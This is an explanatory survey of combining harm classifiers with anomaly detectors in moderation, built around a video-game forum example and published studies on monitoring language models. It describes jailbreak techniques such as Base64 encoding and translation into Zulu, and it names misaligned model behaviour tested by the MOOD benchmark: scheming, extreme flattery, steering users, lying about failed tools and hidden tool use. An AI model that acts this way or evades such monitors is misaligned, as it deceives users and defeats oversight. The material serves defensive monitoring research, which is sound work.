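The table shows posts from the video-game forum whose classifier detects insults but not cheating programs. It gives each post's classifier score as log-odds, which are 0 when the score is 0.5 and −4 when it is 0.02. The anomaly scores are invented. The first design flags a post if its log-odds exceed 0 or its anomaly score exceeds 5. The second adds half the anomaly score to the log-odds and flags any total above 0. The third uses the same thresholds as the first but sends each type of flag to a different queue.

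| Post | Log-odds | Anomaly score | Flag if either fires | Weighted sum | Separate queues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly chat | −4 | 0 | No | −4 (no) | Neither |
| Borderline insult | 0.2 | 0 | Yes | 0.2 (yes) | Known harms |
| Insult in emoji | −0.4 | 3 | No | 1.1 (yes) | Neither |
| Polite offer of a cheating program | −4 | 10 | Yes | 1 (yes) | Anomalies |
| Harmless poem about the game | −4 | 6 | Yes | −1 (no) | Anomalies |

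Flagging a post when either method flags it is simple, and the two scores don't need a common scale, but the false positives add up. If each method wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag 1.99% of them. To get back to 1%, the forum has to raise at least one threshold, which lowers recall.

A weighted sum can catch posts that are slightly suspicious in both ways, such as the insult in emoji. But a confident mistake by the classifier can offset a high anomaly score. With a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the offer of a cheating program would total −1 and pass. The right weight depends on what the new harm looks like, which nobody knows yet.

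Some systems rescale the scores instead of choosing a weight. *CITADEL* (2025), which detects Android malware, uses three scores to decide which apps analysts should label: the gap between the classifier's two highest class probabilities, its confidence, and the distance to the nearest labelled app. It rescales each score to between 0 and 1, reverses the first two so that high values mean uncertainty, and adds all three. *CITADEL* reports that no single score was reliable as malware changed.

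With only two classes, though, the gap and the confidence contain the same information because the two probabilities add up to 1, so uncertainty counts twice. The app that the classifier is surest about can score at most 1 in total, while the app it is least sure about scores at least 2. New malware that the classifier confidently calls harmless would rank below the borderline apps, however strange it was. Extreme items also distort this kind of rescaling. If one app is at a distance of 100 and the rest are within 10, none of the rest can score more than about 0.1 for distance.

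Separate queues avoid having to compare the scores. The forum can act on the classifier's flags automatically and have people review only the anomalies that the classifier hasn't flagged. A sudden wave of harmless anomalies then doesn't interfere with the handling of known harms. This design seems the best suited to finding new harms, because an anomaly score is a reason to look at a post but a poor reason to remove it. None of the experiments below compares it directly with the other designs.

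*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes a fourth arrangement, meant to save computation. A detector that needs little computation checks every prompt for a sudden change in how predictable the text is, and the classifier, which needs more, runs only on prompts that cross a threshold. That makes sense for attacks that produce such a change. It would not help with new harms, because the system flags a prompt only when both methods flag it, and the forum's classifier would still pass the cheating program.

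### A test on seven unseen kinds of failure

Testing a commercial classifier on a new harm is hard because its training data may already include examples. For *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on deliberately restricted data. They released their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), in May 2026.

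The training set has about 85,000 conversations between a person and an AI model. The team took prompts from the HH-RLHF collection, had a language model write responses with varying levels of harmful intent, and used another model to judge which conversations were safe. They then fine-tuned language models to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones. Each of the seven test sets has 583 to 2,203 conversations and shows a kind of failure the team had tried to keep out of the training data.

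They compared a single classifier with several alternatives. One took the highest score from an ensemble of five classifiers. Others added one or both of two anomaly scores: the perplexity of a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations, and the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's internal activations from its activations on those same conversations.

In every case, the threshold flagged 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data, or about 22 of 2,160. The table shows recall for the versions built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters.

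| Kind of failure | Classifier | Ensemble | Classifier + both anomaly scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harm | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 70.0% |
| Scheming (hidden harmful plans in the model's reasoning) | 37.1% | 28.8% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 59.9% |
| Steering users towards harmful choices | 82.7% | 80.4% | 89.7% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
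| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 29.5% | 39.2% |

The last row gives the averages recalculated without known harm. Feng and colleagues present their averages as results on unseen failures, but the numbers match only if known harm is included. Leaving it out lowers every average by about seven points but raises the gain from the anomaly scores from 6.9 points to 7.9.

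The ensemble did worse than a single classifier because its five members gave very similar scores.

### Setting the weight without unseen data

The combined score is

classifier score + λ × anomaly score.

The weight λ has to offset a large difference in scale, because Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100 and the classifier's scores were much smaller. When Feng and colleagues used both anomaly scores, they first normalised and averaged them.

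They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on known harm at a 1% false positive rate. For example, if recall were 90.8% with λ = 0, 91.0% with 0.02, 90.8% with 0.05 and 89.5% with 0.1, they would choose 0.05. This gives the anomaly score as much influence as possible without making the classifier worse at detecting known harm. A moderation team could use the same rule, because it requires only ordinary content and labelled examples of known harms.

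Feng and colleagues may also have used the unseen failures to choose which activations the Mahalanobis score would use. They chose the classifier's activations at the last token of the conversation, and the classifier and Mahalanobis score together then averaged 38.1% on the unseen kinds. The other five options, which used different tokens or the model before fine-tuning, averaged 31.9% to 33.4%, barely above the classifier alone. Feng and colleagues say they picked the version that worked better, but don't say whether they judged this on the unseen failures. If they did, a team with no examples of a new harm should expect a smaller gain.

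### Where the gain came from

All of the improvement came from four of the seven kinds. Average recall rose from 54% to 68% on jailbreaks, scheming, flattery and steering, and stayed at about 1% on the other three.

Perplexity failed on the tool conversations because most of their text is ordinary. In one example, a user asks the model to order a pizza and the model runs a mortgage calculator instead. Only a few tokens are out of place, so they barely change the average. If 490 tokens have an average negative log probability of 2 and ten have 8, perplexity rises only from 7.4 to 8.3. Flattery is easier to detect because the gushing language appears throughout the response.

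The Mahalanobis score did a little better on these kinds without perplexity, catching 8.5% of hidden tool use and 1.8% of insecure code. The highest recall of any Gemma 2 9B method on the three hardest kinds was 14.7%, on hidden tool use. That method used a language model to rate each conversation against written principles, but it caught only half of the known harms.

The gain also depends on the false positive rate. Adding both scores raised the published average from 33.7% to 35.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and from 44.1% to 50.2% at 2%. (These figures come from an appendix whose results at 1% differ slightly from the main results.) A service that can tolerate very few false positives would therefore gain less from the combination.

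The two anomaly scores added between 6.0 and 8.5 points on the unseen kinds for five of the six models the team tried, but only 0.4 points for the largest Gemma model. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 29.9% with anomaly scores, compared with 28.5% for a classifier from the same family that was about 20 times larger. This is a good argument for adding anomaly scores when a team can run only a small classifier.

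Some of the unseen failures may also be less new than others. An AI judge checked the classifier's training conversations for each kind and found apparent examples of steering in 7.8% of the conversations, more than for any other kind. Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to errors by the judge. Still, the classifier detected steering better than any other unseen kind, at 82.7%.

### What carries over to user content

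MOOD tests for misbehaviour by an AI model, while a moderator usually wants to find harm by users. Jailbreaks are the closest match, because the user's message is the unusual part. The other six kinds of misbehaviour have no direct equivalent in posts or reviews, so the recall figures are weak evidence of how many scams or hateful posts a combined system would catch.

The general pattern is more likely to carry over. A classifier that works well on known kinds of harm can miss nearly all examples of a new kind, training several copies doesn't fix this, and anomaly scores help with some new kinds but not others. The method for choosing λ also works for any kind of content.

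Precision would remain low. If one item in 1,000 showed an unseen failure and recall matched the averages above, about 3.8% of the combined system's flags would be correct, compared with 3.0% for the classifier alone. Even this low precision depends on the harmless items resembling the training data, so that only 1% of them are flagged.

### The Swahili test

To see what happens when harmless content is unfamiliar, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The thresholds stayed the same.

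| Method | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.0% |
| Classifier + perplexity | 10.9% |
| Classifier + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Classifier + both | 97.8% |
| Classifier + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples in the reference data | 7.6% |

The version with the Mahalanobis score flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of conversations with insecure code. The score measured unfamiliarity, and a change of language raised it far more than a security flaw did.

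Twenty examples fixed most of the problem without reducing average recall on the misaligned conversations. Even among tens of thousands of conversations, so few can greatly increase the spread that Mahalanobis distance allows for. Suppose the reference set has 40,000 conversations, and Swahili ones lie 100 standard deviations from the average in a direction where the others hardly vary. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 6, since 20/40,000 × 100² = 5. They are then only about 41 standard deviations away.

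The repair takes little work once someone has noticed the problem and checked that the content is harmless. But the remaining 7.6% is well above the 1% rate for familiar conversations. A real service also has many languages, dialects and subjects that might each need their own examples.

MOOD includes no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether the repaired detector would still flag harm in Swahili. It also can't show whether the classifier scores perfectly on harmless Swahili because it can tell harmful from harmless conversations in that language or because it flags nothing in it.

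### Whether more varied training data would be enough

A classifier that learned from enough kinds of harm might recognise new ones without an anomaly detector. Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of the seven unseen kinds into the training data. They measured recall on each kind in two ways. First, they trained six classifiers, each with one of the other six kinds added, and counted a conversation as found if any of them flagged it. Second, they trained a single classifier with all six added.

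| Unseen kind | Any of six classifiers | One classifier trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Steering | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Lying about tools | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average | 47.0% | 51.8% |

The comparison was meant to separate the effect of varied training data from that of resemblance between kinds of harm. For example, training on one set of tool conversations helps with the other, and both columns include that benefit. Only the second column can include any extra benefit from learning about many harms together. The second column was clearly higher for scheming and hidden tool use and about the same or lower for most of the rest, so Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data helps only with some failures.

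That comparison puts varied data at a slight disadvantage, because each of the six classifiers wrongly flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. Together they could flag up to 6%, while the single classifier flags only 1%.

In the same results, varied training data raised recall more than anomaly scores did. The classifier trained on six extra kinds averaged 51.8% recall on the kind left out, compared with 39.2% for the original classifier with both anomaly scores. It had higher recall with all six base models. Much of the difference came from the two overlapping sets about tools. Without them, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%, and scheming accounts for all of the remaining difference.

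A team that has labelled examples of many harms should therefore train on all of them before expecting much from an anomaly detector. That still wouldn't be enough, since the classifier trained on six extra kinds of harm missed 98% of the insecure code. The published results don't combine varied training data with anomaly scores, which would probably be the most useful combination to test.

### New techniques for known harms

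Jailbreaks change over time even when the harmful requests inside them stay the same. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, for *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. They trained a classifier on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

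Retraining the classifier every week on its own labels largely solved this problem. Each week, the current classifier labelled all the new prompts, and the next version learned from those unchecked labels along with the older data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained classifier's recall over the whole period was 99.7%, compared with 95.8% for the classifier that wasn't retrained. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt did no better.

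This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. About 3,000 of them came from only 76 templates posted on a public website. Piet and colleagues drew ten a day based on each template's popularity at the time, then paired them with different harmful requests. A classifier that recognised a template once would probably recognise it again, so its labels were nearly always right.

Self-labelling is riskier when the classifier starts with fewer correct labels. When the first classifier had only one week of correct labels, weekly retraining reduced recall at a 1% false positive rate from 98.0% to 97.5%. Retraining only on the half of the data that the classifier was least sure about also did worse than not retraining, even when the classifier started with a full month of correct labels. The classifier is most likely to mislabel those items. In uncertainty sampling, a person would label them,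 so this result isn't evidence against that method.

A completely new technique would defeat self-labelling, because the classifier would mark it as harmless and then train on the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second monitor that needs no labelled jailbreaks and looks at what a prompt does:

1. Use OpenAI's moderation service to check whether the chatbot's response was harmful, and stop if it wasn't.
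2. Have a language model separate the harmful request from the text around it.
3. Put ten other harmful requests, each of a different type, into that surrounding text and send them to a small chatbot.
4. Flag the original prompt if the responses contain at least five types of harm.

The idea is that a general-purpose jailbreak will work for many kinds of request, while an ordinary prompt won't. At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response. (The introduction prints the 4.1% as the monitor's true positive rate.) It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, including those that failed. The retrained classifier missed 0.2%.

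The monitor still caught some of the jailbreaks that the classifier missed. Of those misses, 57% had produced a harmful response, and the monitor caught 75% of the harmful ones. These percentages probably describe very few prompts, because a miss rate of 0.2% is only about eight jailbreaks out of 3,900. The figures would fit seven misses, where four produced harmful responses and the monitor caught three of those four.

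Piet and colleagues got better evidence from a larger test of two families of computer-generated attacks that were absent from the data, with more than 1,000 prompts from each. Among the prompts that produced harmful responses, the monitor caught 51% of one family and 79% of the other, while the retrained classifier caught 10% and 14%.

They also tried flagging a prompt when either method fired. This raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. It added few false positives, probably because the monitor ignores every prompt whose response looks harmless.

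This monitor is not an anomaly detector in the sense used so far, because it doesn't measure distance from reference data. It relies on a classifier of known harms in its first and last steps. It can discover a new technique for getting a chatbot to produce violent or hateful text, but it would stop at step 1 if the chatbot produced a kind of harm that the moderation service didn't cover.

### Anomaly scores and uncertainty sampling at equal review cost

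The experiments above compare detectors at the same false positive rate. A team with a fixed number of reviewers also needs to know which method finds more when people label the same number of items. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) contains the closest test on harmful content.

The task was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. The classifier started with 100 labelled comments, including 50 hateful towards Muslims and none hateful towards other religious groups. Each method then chose 1,000 more comments for labelling. The table shows how well the final classifier did, averaged over 25 runs.

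| Method of choosing comments | Recall on hate towards other religions | Recall on hate towards Muslims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Core-set selection | 16% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

Discriminative active learning trains a second model to distinguish labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the unlabelled comments that look least like the labelled set. This is close to anomaly detection with the labelled comments as reference data. About 101 of its 1,000 picks were hateful, and 94 of those targeted the religions missing from the starting set. Uncertainty sampling found about 69 hateful comments, and around 27 of them targeted those religions.

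Those counts are a better guide to how well each method explores than the 2% in the table. After uncertainty sampling, the classifier also missed 90% of hate towards Muslims, so the failure to find new targets was not the only problem. Uncertainty sampling had worked much better in the earlier tests by Kirk and colleagues, but at least 5% of the items in those tests were abusive.

Core-set selection also picks distant items, yet it did no better than random sampling, and Silcock and Löwe can't explain why. In a second test, on news topics that were easier to tell apart, almost every method found the missing topic, and uncertainty sampling had the highest F1. Precision on the hate speech task stayed below 0.2 with every method, so more than four in five of the final classifier's flags were wrong.

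This still isn't a test on a new harm, because hate towards Jews or Hindus belongs to the same named category as hate towards Muslims, and the labels already marked it as hateful. No published study seems to compare uncertainty sampling with anomaly detection, using the same amount of review, on a harm that the labels don't cover at all.

Results from malware research are less clear. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) compared methods of choosing which apps to label, with the same number of labels a month for each method, from 50 to 400. The anomaly score measured an app's distance from the nearest known family. With a simple linear classifier and 50 labels a month, uncertainty sampling reached an F1 of 87.7% on the first of two datasets, compared with 71.7% for the anomaly score. With neural networks retrained from the previous month's version,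 the anomaly score did better in six of eight comparisons. The networks also differed in design, so the choice of apps may not explain all of the improvement.

A score that combined both ideas did best. It treats the classifier's prediction as the true label, then measures how badly that label fits both the classifier's own probabilities and the labels of the most similar known apps. With the same neural network and 200 labels a month, this score reached an F1 of 92.7%, compared with 91.5% for uncertainty sampling.

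The difference can matter more in a single case than it does on average. In June 2014, a ransomware family called Mecor appeared in the data, and both the linear classifier and the new system missed every sample. The mixed score sent some to analysts that month, and the system's F1 recovered from 83% to 94% in July. Uncertainty sampling didn't select any Mecor samples for the rest of the year. However, malware made up 10% of the apps in these tests, so analysts had far fewer harmless items to review than most moderators would.

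In an older test, Lakkaraju and colleagues used their pictures of cats and dogs to compare ways of finding confident mistakes. A method that used reviewers' answers as they came in did better than choosing the images farthest from the training data or those the classifier was least certain about. It sorted similar images into groups, sampled from each, and then took more from the groups where reviewers kept finding errors.

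## Turning flagged items into a named harm and new training data

An anomaly detector gives moderators a list of unusual posts, most of them harmless. Before a classifier can learn from them, someone has to work out which posts belong together, what each group is about, whether it is harmful and whether a rule forbids it. Language models can now group and describe posts cheaply, but a person still needs to judge harm. A system that skips that judgment can train its classifier to block harmless content.

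### One week's queue

Suppose the detector on the video-game forum flags 1,000 posts in a week. Software first removes near-identical copies, which leaves 400 distinct posts. It records how many copies each post had and how many accounts posted them, because a message pasted by 50 new accounts is more suspicious than one from a single person. It then groups similar posts, and a language model writes a short description of each group. A moderator reads the description and several posts from the group, since the description may fit only some of those posts.

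| Group | Distinct posts | Moderator's verdict | Does a rule cover it? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about a new game | 200 | Harmless | – | Add to the reference data |
| Poems about games | 60 | Harmless | – | Add to the reference data |
| Insults in emoji | 25 | Harmful | Yes | Label and retrain |
| Offers of a cheating program | 15 | Harmful | No | Write a rule, then label and retrain |
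| Posts that fit no group | 100 | Mixed | Varies | Read one by one |

The emoji insults already break a rule, so labelled examples can be used to train the classifier to catch them. The forum has to decide what it forbids about the cheating programs before labelling examples of them. If the rule is just "no cheats", some labellers will apply it to players who complain about cheats and others won't.

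Some new problems don't need a classifier. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, works with outside experts to stress-test its policies. During the 2024 US election, one of these partners helped Anthropic understand when Claude might give outdated information, and Anthropic added a banner that directed people to a reliable source on voting.

The last row of the table is easy to neglect. The first example of a new harm usually belongs to no group, so a team that reviews only groups won't notice the harm until it has happened several times.

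### Naming new kinds of illicit advertising

In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) study text that promotes illegal goods and services on Twitter and in search results. They wanted to find categories missing from their list of 12, which included drugs, gambling and hacking.

Ordinary clustering of word and sentence embeddings was too vague to help. One cluster mixed hacking, counterfeiting and fraud, and another mixed surrogacy, gambling and pornography. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings, which capture general similarity in wording but miss finer differences between illegal trades. Sellers of forged diplomas and sellers of stolen accounts, for example, may well use the same sales language.

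Their alternative uses language models in two steps. First, Mistral, a small open model, writes a short name for the illegal activity in each text, such as "luxury-goods-counterfeit". Then a model takes the full list of names, groups those that describe the same activity, and gives each group a title and a summary. Wu and colleagues tried two prompts for the first step. The anchored prompt listed the known categories but allowed the model to propose a new one, while the open prompt listed none.

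| | Anchored prompt | Open prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct names | 197 | 2,909 |
| New categories after merging | 2 | 8 |

The eight new categories include usury, illegal immigration and software piracy. When the prompt listed the known categories, the model probably assigned many unfamiliar texts to them. The open prompt is therefore better for finding new categories, although it produces far more names to merge.

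Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. The model had to separate illicit from harmless text, using example texts that left out one illicit category. It recognised 85% of the money-laundering texts with no examples, but only 76% with examples of other harms. Recall also fell for pornography and illegal marketing. It rose for the other nine categories, most of all for fraud, where it went from 51% to 88%.

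The evidence for the eight categories is thin. In what they describe as a qualitative analysis, Wu and colleagues judged the groups coherent and useful for moderation. They give no error rate, so we can't tell how many texts got the wrong name or how many names were put in the wrong group. Another reader might not count eight new categories, since usury could arguably go under financial fraud and pirated software under counterfeit goods.

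The prompt also told the model to name the illegal activity in each text, which didn't allow for harmless texts. On the forum's queue, the model might invent an offence for every poem. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question forces Claude to find something wrong in every conversation, it will, however minor the fault. The appendix recommends adding an explicit "nothing notable" option or filtering the conversations first.

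In a separate test, Wu and colleagues measured errors by having Mistral classify unfiltered tweets as illicit or harmless and having people audit 1,000 of its predictions. Recall was 92.4% and precision 68.7%. Among tweets that Mistral flagged and an existing Twitter classifier did not, 61.8% were illicit or borderline, and the rest were mistakes. Wu and colleagues recommend sending such tweets to human experts, whose labels can then train a cheaper classifier.

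### Grouping whole conversations with Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
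2. Software turns the answers to one question into embeddings and groups them with k-means, which assigns each answer to the nearest of k centres.
3. Claude writes a title and summary for each group, based on a sample of its conversations.
4. Claude and k-means arrange the groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics to thousands of narrow ones.
5. Analysts browse the groups on a map, which they can colour by size, growth or classifier score.

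Clio clusters short descriptions of what each user wanted, so it can group requests that are worded very differently. The method that failed for Wu and colleagues clustered the original wording. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio's groups matched the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations are messier, so 94% is probably optimistic. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

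Privacy protections limit what Clio can show. In ordinary research, it drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude removes groups whose summaries contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. With that minimum, a run on 250,000 conversations, the size of Anthropic's recent runs, could not show any behaviour found in fewer than about one in 5,000 conversations.

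Anthropic plans to raise this minimum number of users substantially, after giving a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from published summaries. The team identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project. A higher minimum would protect people better but hide more rare behaviour from researchers.

For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum size and the privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

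Clio found a set of accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The accounts were working together to abuse the service, but no single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that scored conversations one at a time would have missed the abuse. Clio also found accounts that used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play and others that resold access to Claude, and Anthropic removed all of these accounts.

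Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for gaps in Anthropic's classifiers. Claude rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the team compared the average rating in each group with the share that the classifiers flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the team found several weaknesses:

- The classifiers often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text.
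- They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.
- They wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons.

Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* reports that the Clio team passed the Dungeons & Dragons problem to Anthropic's trust and safety team, which refined its classifiers.

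These finds are useful, but Anthropic's rules already covered the harms in them. The company also used Clio to look for harms it hadn't foreseen, after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer and again before the 2024 US election. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, which its policy already banned. The paper names no new kind of harm from either search.

The comparison with classifiers can also miss harms, because it assumes that Claude's ratings are correct. If neither Claude nor the classifiers recognise a harm, its group will look fine on both measures. Conversely, Anthropic warns that Claude's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the prompt favours clear descriptions of harmful behaviour.

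### How verdicts can change the ranking

A detector can use moderators' verdicts on flagged posts to reorder the rest of the queue. Pelleg and Moore, in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (2004), describe an astronomer with the same problem as a moderator. In their example, 0.1% of the objects in a sky survey are anomalies, but only 1% of those are worth studying. They call the rest "boring anomalies", such as satellite trails. They want the expert to see at least one member of every rare category after labelling as few objects as possible.

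In each round, the expert labels a small batch of items, creating new categories as needed. Pelleg and Moore found that experts prefer this to marking items "interesting" or "boring", and they can split or rename a category later. Software then fits a mixture model to all the data, keeping the labelled items in clusters that match their labels, and chooses the next batch.

The results depend heavily on how items are chosen. Picking the items with the lowest likelihood under the whole model tends to return scattered extremes, because a small, tight group close to a large cluster can look ordinary. Picking the most ambiguous items, as uncertainty sampling does, did worse than random on simulated data. The best method was usually to pick, from the items assigned to each cluster, those that fit it worst, so that small clusters count as much as large ones.

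With this method, an expert would see a member of the smallest class in one astronomical catalogue after labelling about 250 records. Random sampling would need about 58,000 labels on average, because that class had only 24 of the 1.4 million records. On a very noisy dataset of shellfish (abalone) measurements, however, random sampling was the best long-term strategy.

*Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (He and Carbonell) presents a method that looks for tight groups directly, by finding places where the density of the data changes sharply. One of its examples is a new pattern of fraud among legitimate financial transactions. The method could suit spam, which often forms tight clusters.

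Das, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, ask the expert a simpler question, whether the top-ranked item is a real anomaly. Their detector adds up many simple scores, and the expert's answers change how much each score counts. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, give a version that is easy to work through by hand.

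Suppose the forum's detector adds a score for unusual layout and a score for unusual terms, each with a starting weight of 1. When a reviewer judges a post harmless, each weight falls by 0.05 times the post's score on that feature, and when a reviewer judges it harmful, each weight rises by the same amount.

| Post | Layout | Terms | Total at the start | After "harmless" for the first poem | After "harmful" for the open offer |
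|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poem | 8 | 1 | 9.00 | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| Second poem | 7 | 1 | 8.00 | 5.15 | 5.80 |
| Open offer of a cheating program | 1 | 6 | 7.00 | 6.30 | Reviewed |
| Milder offer | 1 | 5 | 6.00 | 5.35 | 6.90 |
| Friendly chat | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.90 |

The first poem tops the list, and the moderator marks it harmless. The weight on layout drops to 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.6, and the weight on terms drops to 0.95. The open offer now scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.3 and moves to the top. Without the update, the moderator would have read the second poem before the open offer.

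Siddiqui and colleagues applied the same idea to an isolation forest, giving every branch of every tree its own weight. They tested it on activity logs from three computers that a security team had attacked as an exercise. On the first computer, 42 of about 137,000 processes, files and connections were part of the attack. An analyst would reach the first of them after an average of 42.7 reviews without feedback and 2.7 with it. The figures were 61.8 and 8.1 on the second computer, and 41.4 and 21 on the third. The analysts were simulated and always gave correct verdicts.

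Das and colleagues' method chooses weights that fit all the verdicts so far while staying close to the original weights. It can learn even if every verdict has been "harmless", because it uses an item at the edge of the top 3% of the ranking as a stand-in for a real anomaly. This would help a moderation team in its first weeks. In their tests, with at most 100 reviews, the method always beat a ranking that ignored feedback, but they assumed that the verdicts were correct.

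Both methods try to find as many anomalies as possible, which isn't quite what someone looking for new harms wants. In the table, the next post after the open offer is another offer of a cheating program. Once the forum has named that harm, it should leave further examples to the classifier. It could also apply only the "harmless" verdicts to the anomaly ranking. Siddiqui and colleagues found that this was generally better than no feedback, but sometimes much worse than using both kinds of verdict.

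### Learning from the new labels

Fifteen posts about cheating programs are too few to train most classifiers, but a team can start with a language model given a definition and some examples in its prompt. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) reports that a single example or definition can be enough to make such a model block a new category. In the paper's tests, a model's F1 for harmful content fell from 88.7% on benchmark data to 79.5% on posts from the social network Mastodon. Adding Mastodon examples to the prompt, with reasons for their labels, raised it to 87.5%.

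Wu and colleagues report that putting 200 labeled examples in a prompt worked about as well as retraining on 4,480, with an F1 of 0.94 compared with 0.95. They describe this as needing 22 times fewer labels, but software picked the most similar examples for each new text, apparently from the full set of 4,480, so people would still have had to label all of them.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, automate every step from flagging to retraining. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator with a customer-service chatbot. They began by testing LlamaGuard, a widely used guard model. It caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% of the same kind of prompt encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

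AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier built on GPT-2. It flags a prompt as unfamiliar if the prompt's Mahalanobis distance from both the safe and the unsafe training prompts exceeds a threshold that 99% of the training prompts fall below. Each flagged prompt then triggers an update using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

The detection test used 954 ordinary prompts and 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten techniques. Recall was 95.5%, precision 96.8% and F1 96.1%. By those figures, the detector flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5% of them. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a new jailbreak, precision would drop to about 2.7%.

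The jailbreaks may also have been easy to tell apart. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on prompts of under 100 characters, and several of the jailbreak techniques wrap a request in a much longer text. They used 17,176 other jailbreaks during training to teach the model what unfamiliar prompts look like, but they don't report checking whether that collection included any of the ten test techniques. The test included no harmless prompts in unusual formats.

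AdaptiveGuard learned quickly, reaching its best recall on a new technique after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), each using one prompt. LlamaGuard needed a median of four. Base64 and translation into Zulu took longer than most. In another test, a single model learned all ten techniques in a row and caught 100% of the held-out examples of each. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that it remembered earlier techniques, but they describe testing it only on the technique it had just learned.

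They measured forgetting by the F1 score on the 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. F1 stayed at about 85% throughout the LoRA updates. When they updated all of the model's weights instead, F1 ended at 80% and the model caught 100% of jailbreaks.

That second result may be worse than it looks. Of the 954 prompts, 640 are unsafe, so a guard that blocked everything would catch every jailbreak and have an F1 of 0.80 for unsafe prompts. Even an F1 of 0.85 could come from a guard that catches 80% of unsafe prompts and blocks 16% of safe ones, or from one that catches 95% and blocks 57%. Yang and colleagues give no false positive rate after the updates, and the updates used only unsafe prompts, so nothing in them would discourage the model from blocking too much.

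### How the loop fails

A detector can keep flagging the same kind of harmless novelty. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a standard example from computer security, a system's password file, which looks anomalous because programs use it in an unusual way that every analyst already understands. Adding one reviewed item to the reference data may not stop the repeated flags. If a nearest-neighbour score uses the third-closest reference item, the forum needs at least three similar poems in its reference data before the next one looks ordinary.

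Changing the weights works faster but affects more posts. In the example above, a threat written in verse with the same scores as the first poem would fall from 9 to 5.75 and rank below the offer of a cheating program. A team that dismisses a group should therefore keep reading a few of the new posts in it, and go back to the whole group if one is harmful.

If the detector refits on recent traffic, a new harm can also become part of the reference data, and the detector may stop flagging it. Slow review makes this more likely. If the detector refits every week and moderators take ten days to work through its flags, offers of the cheating program may stop looking unusual before anyone has read the first one.

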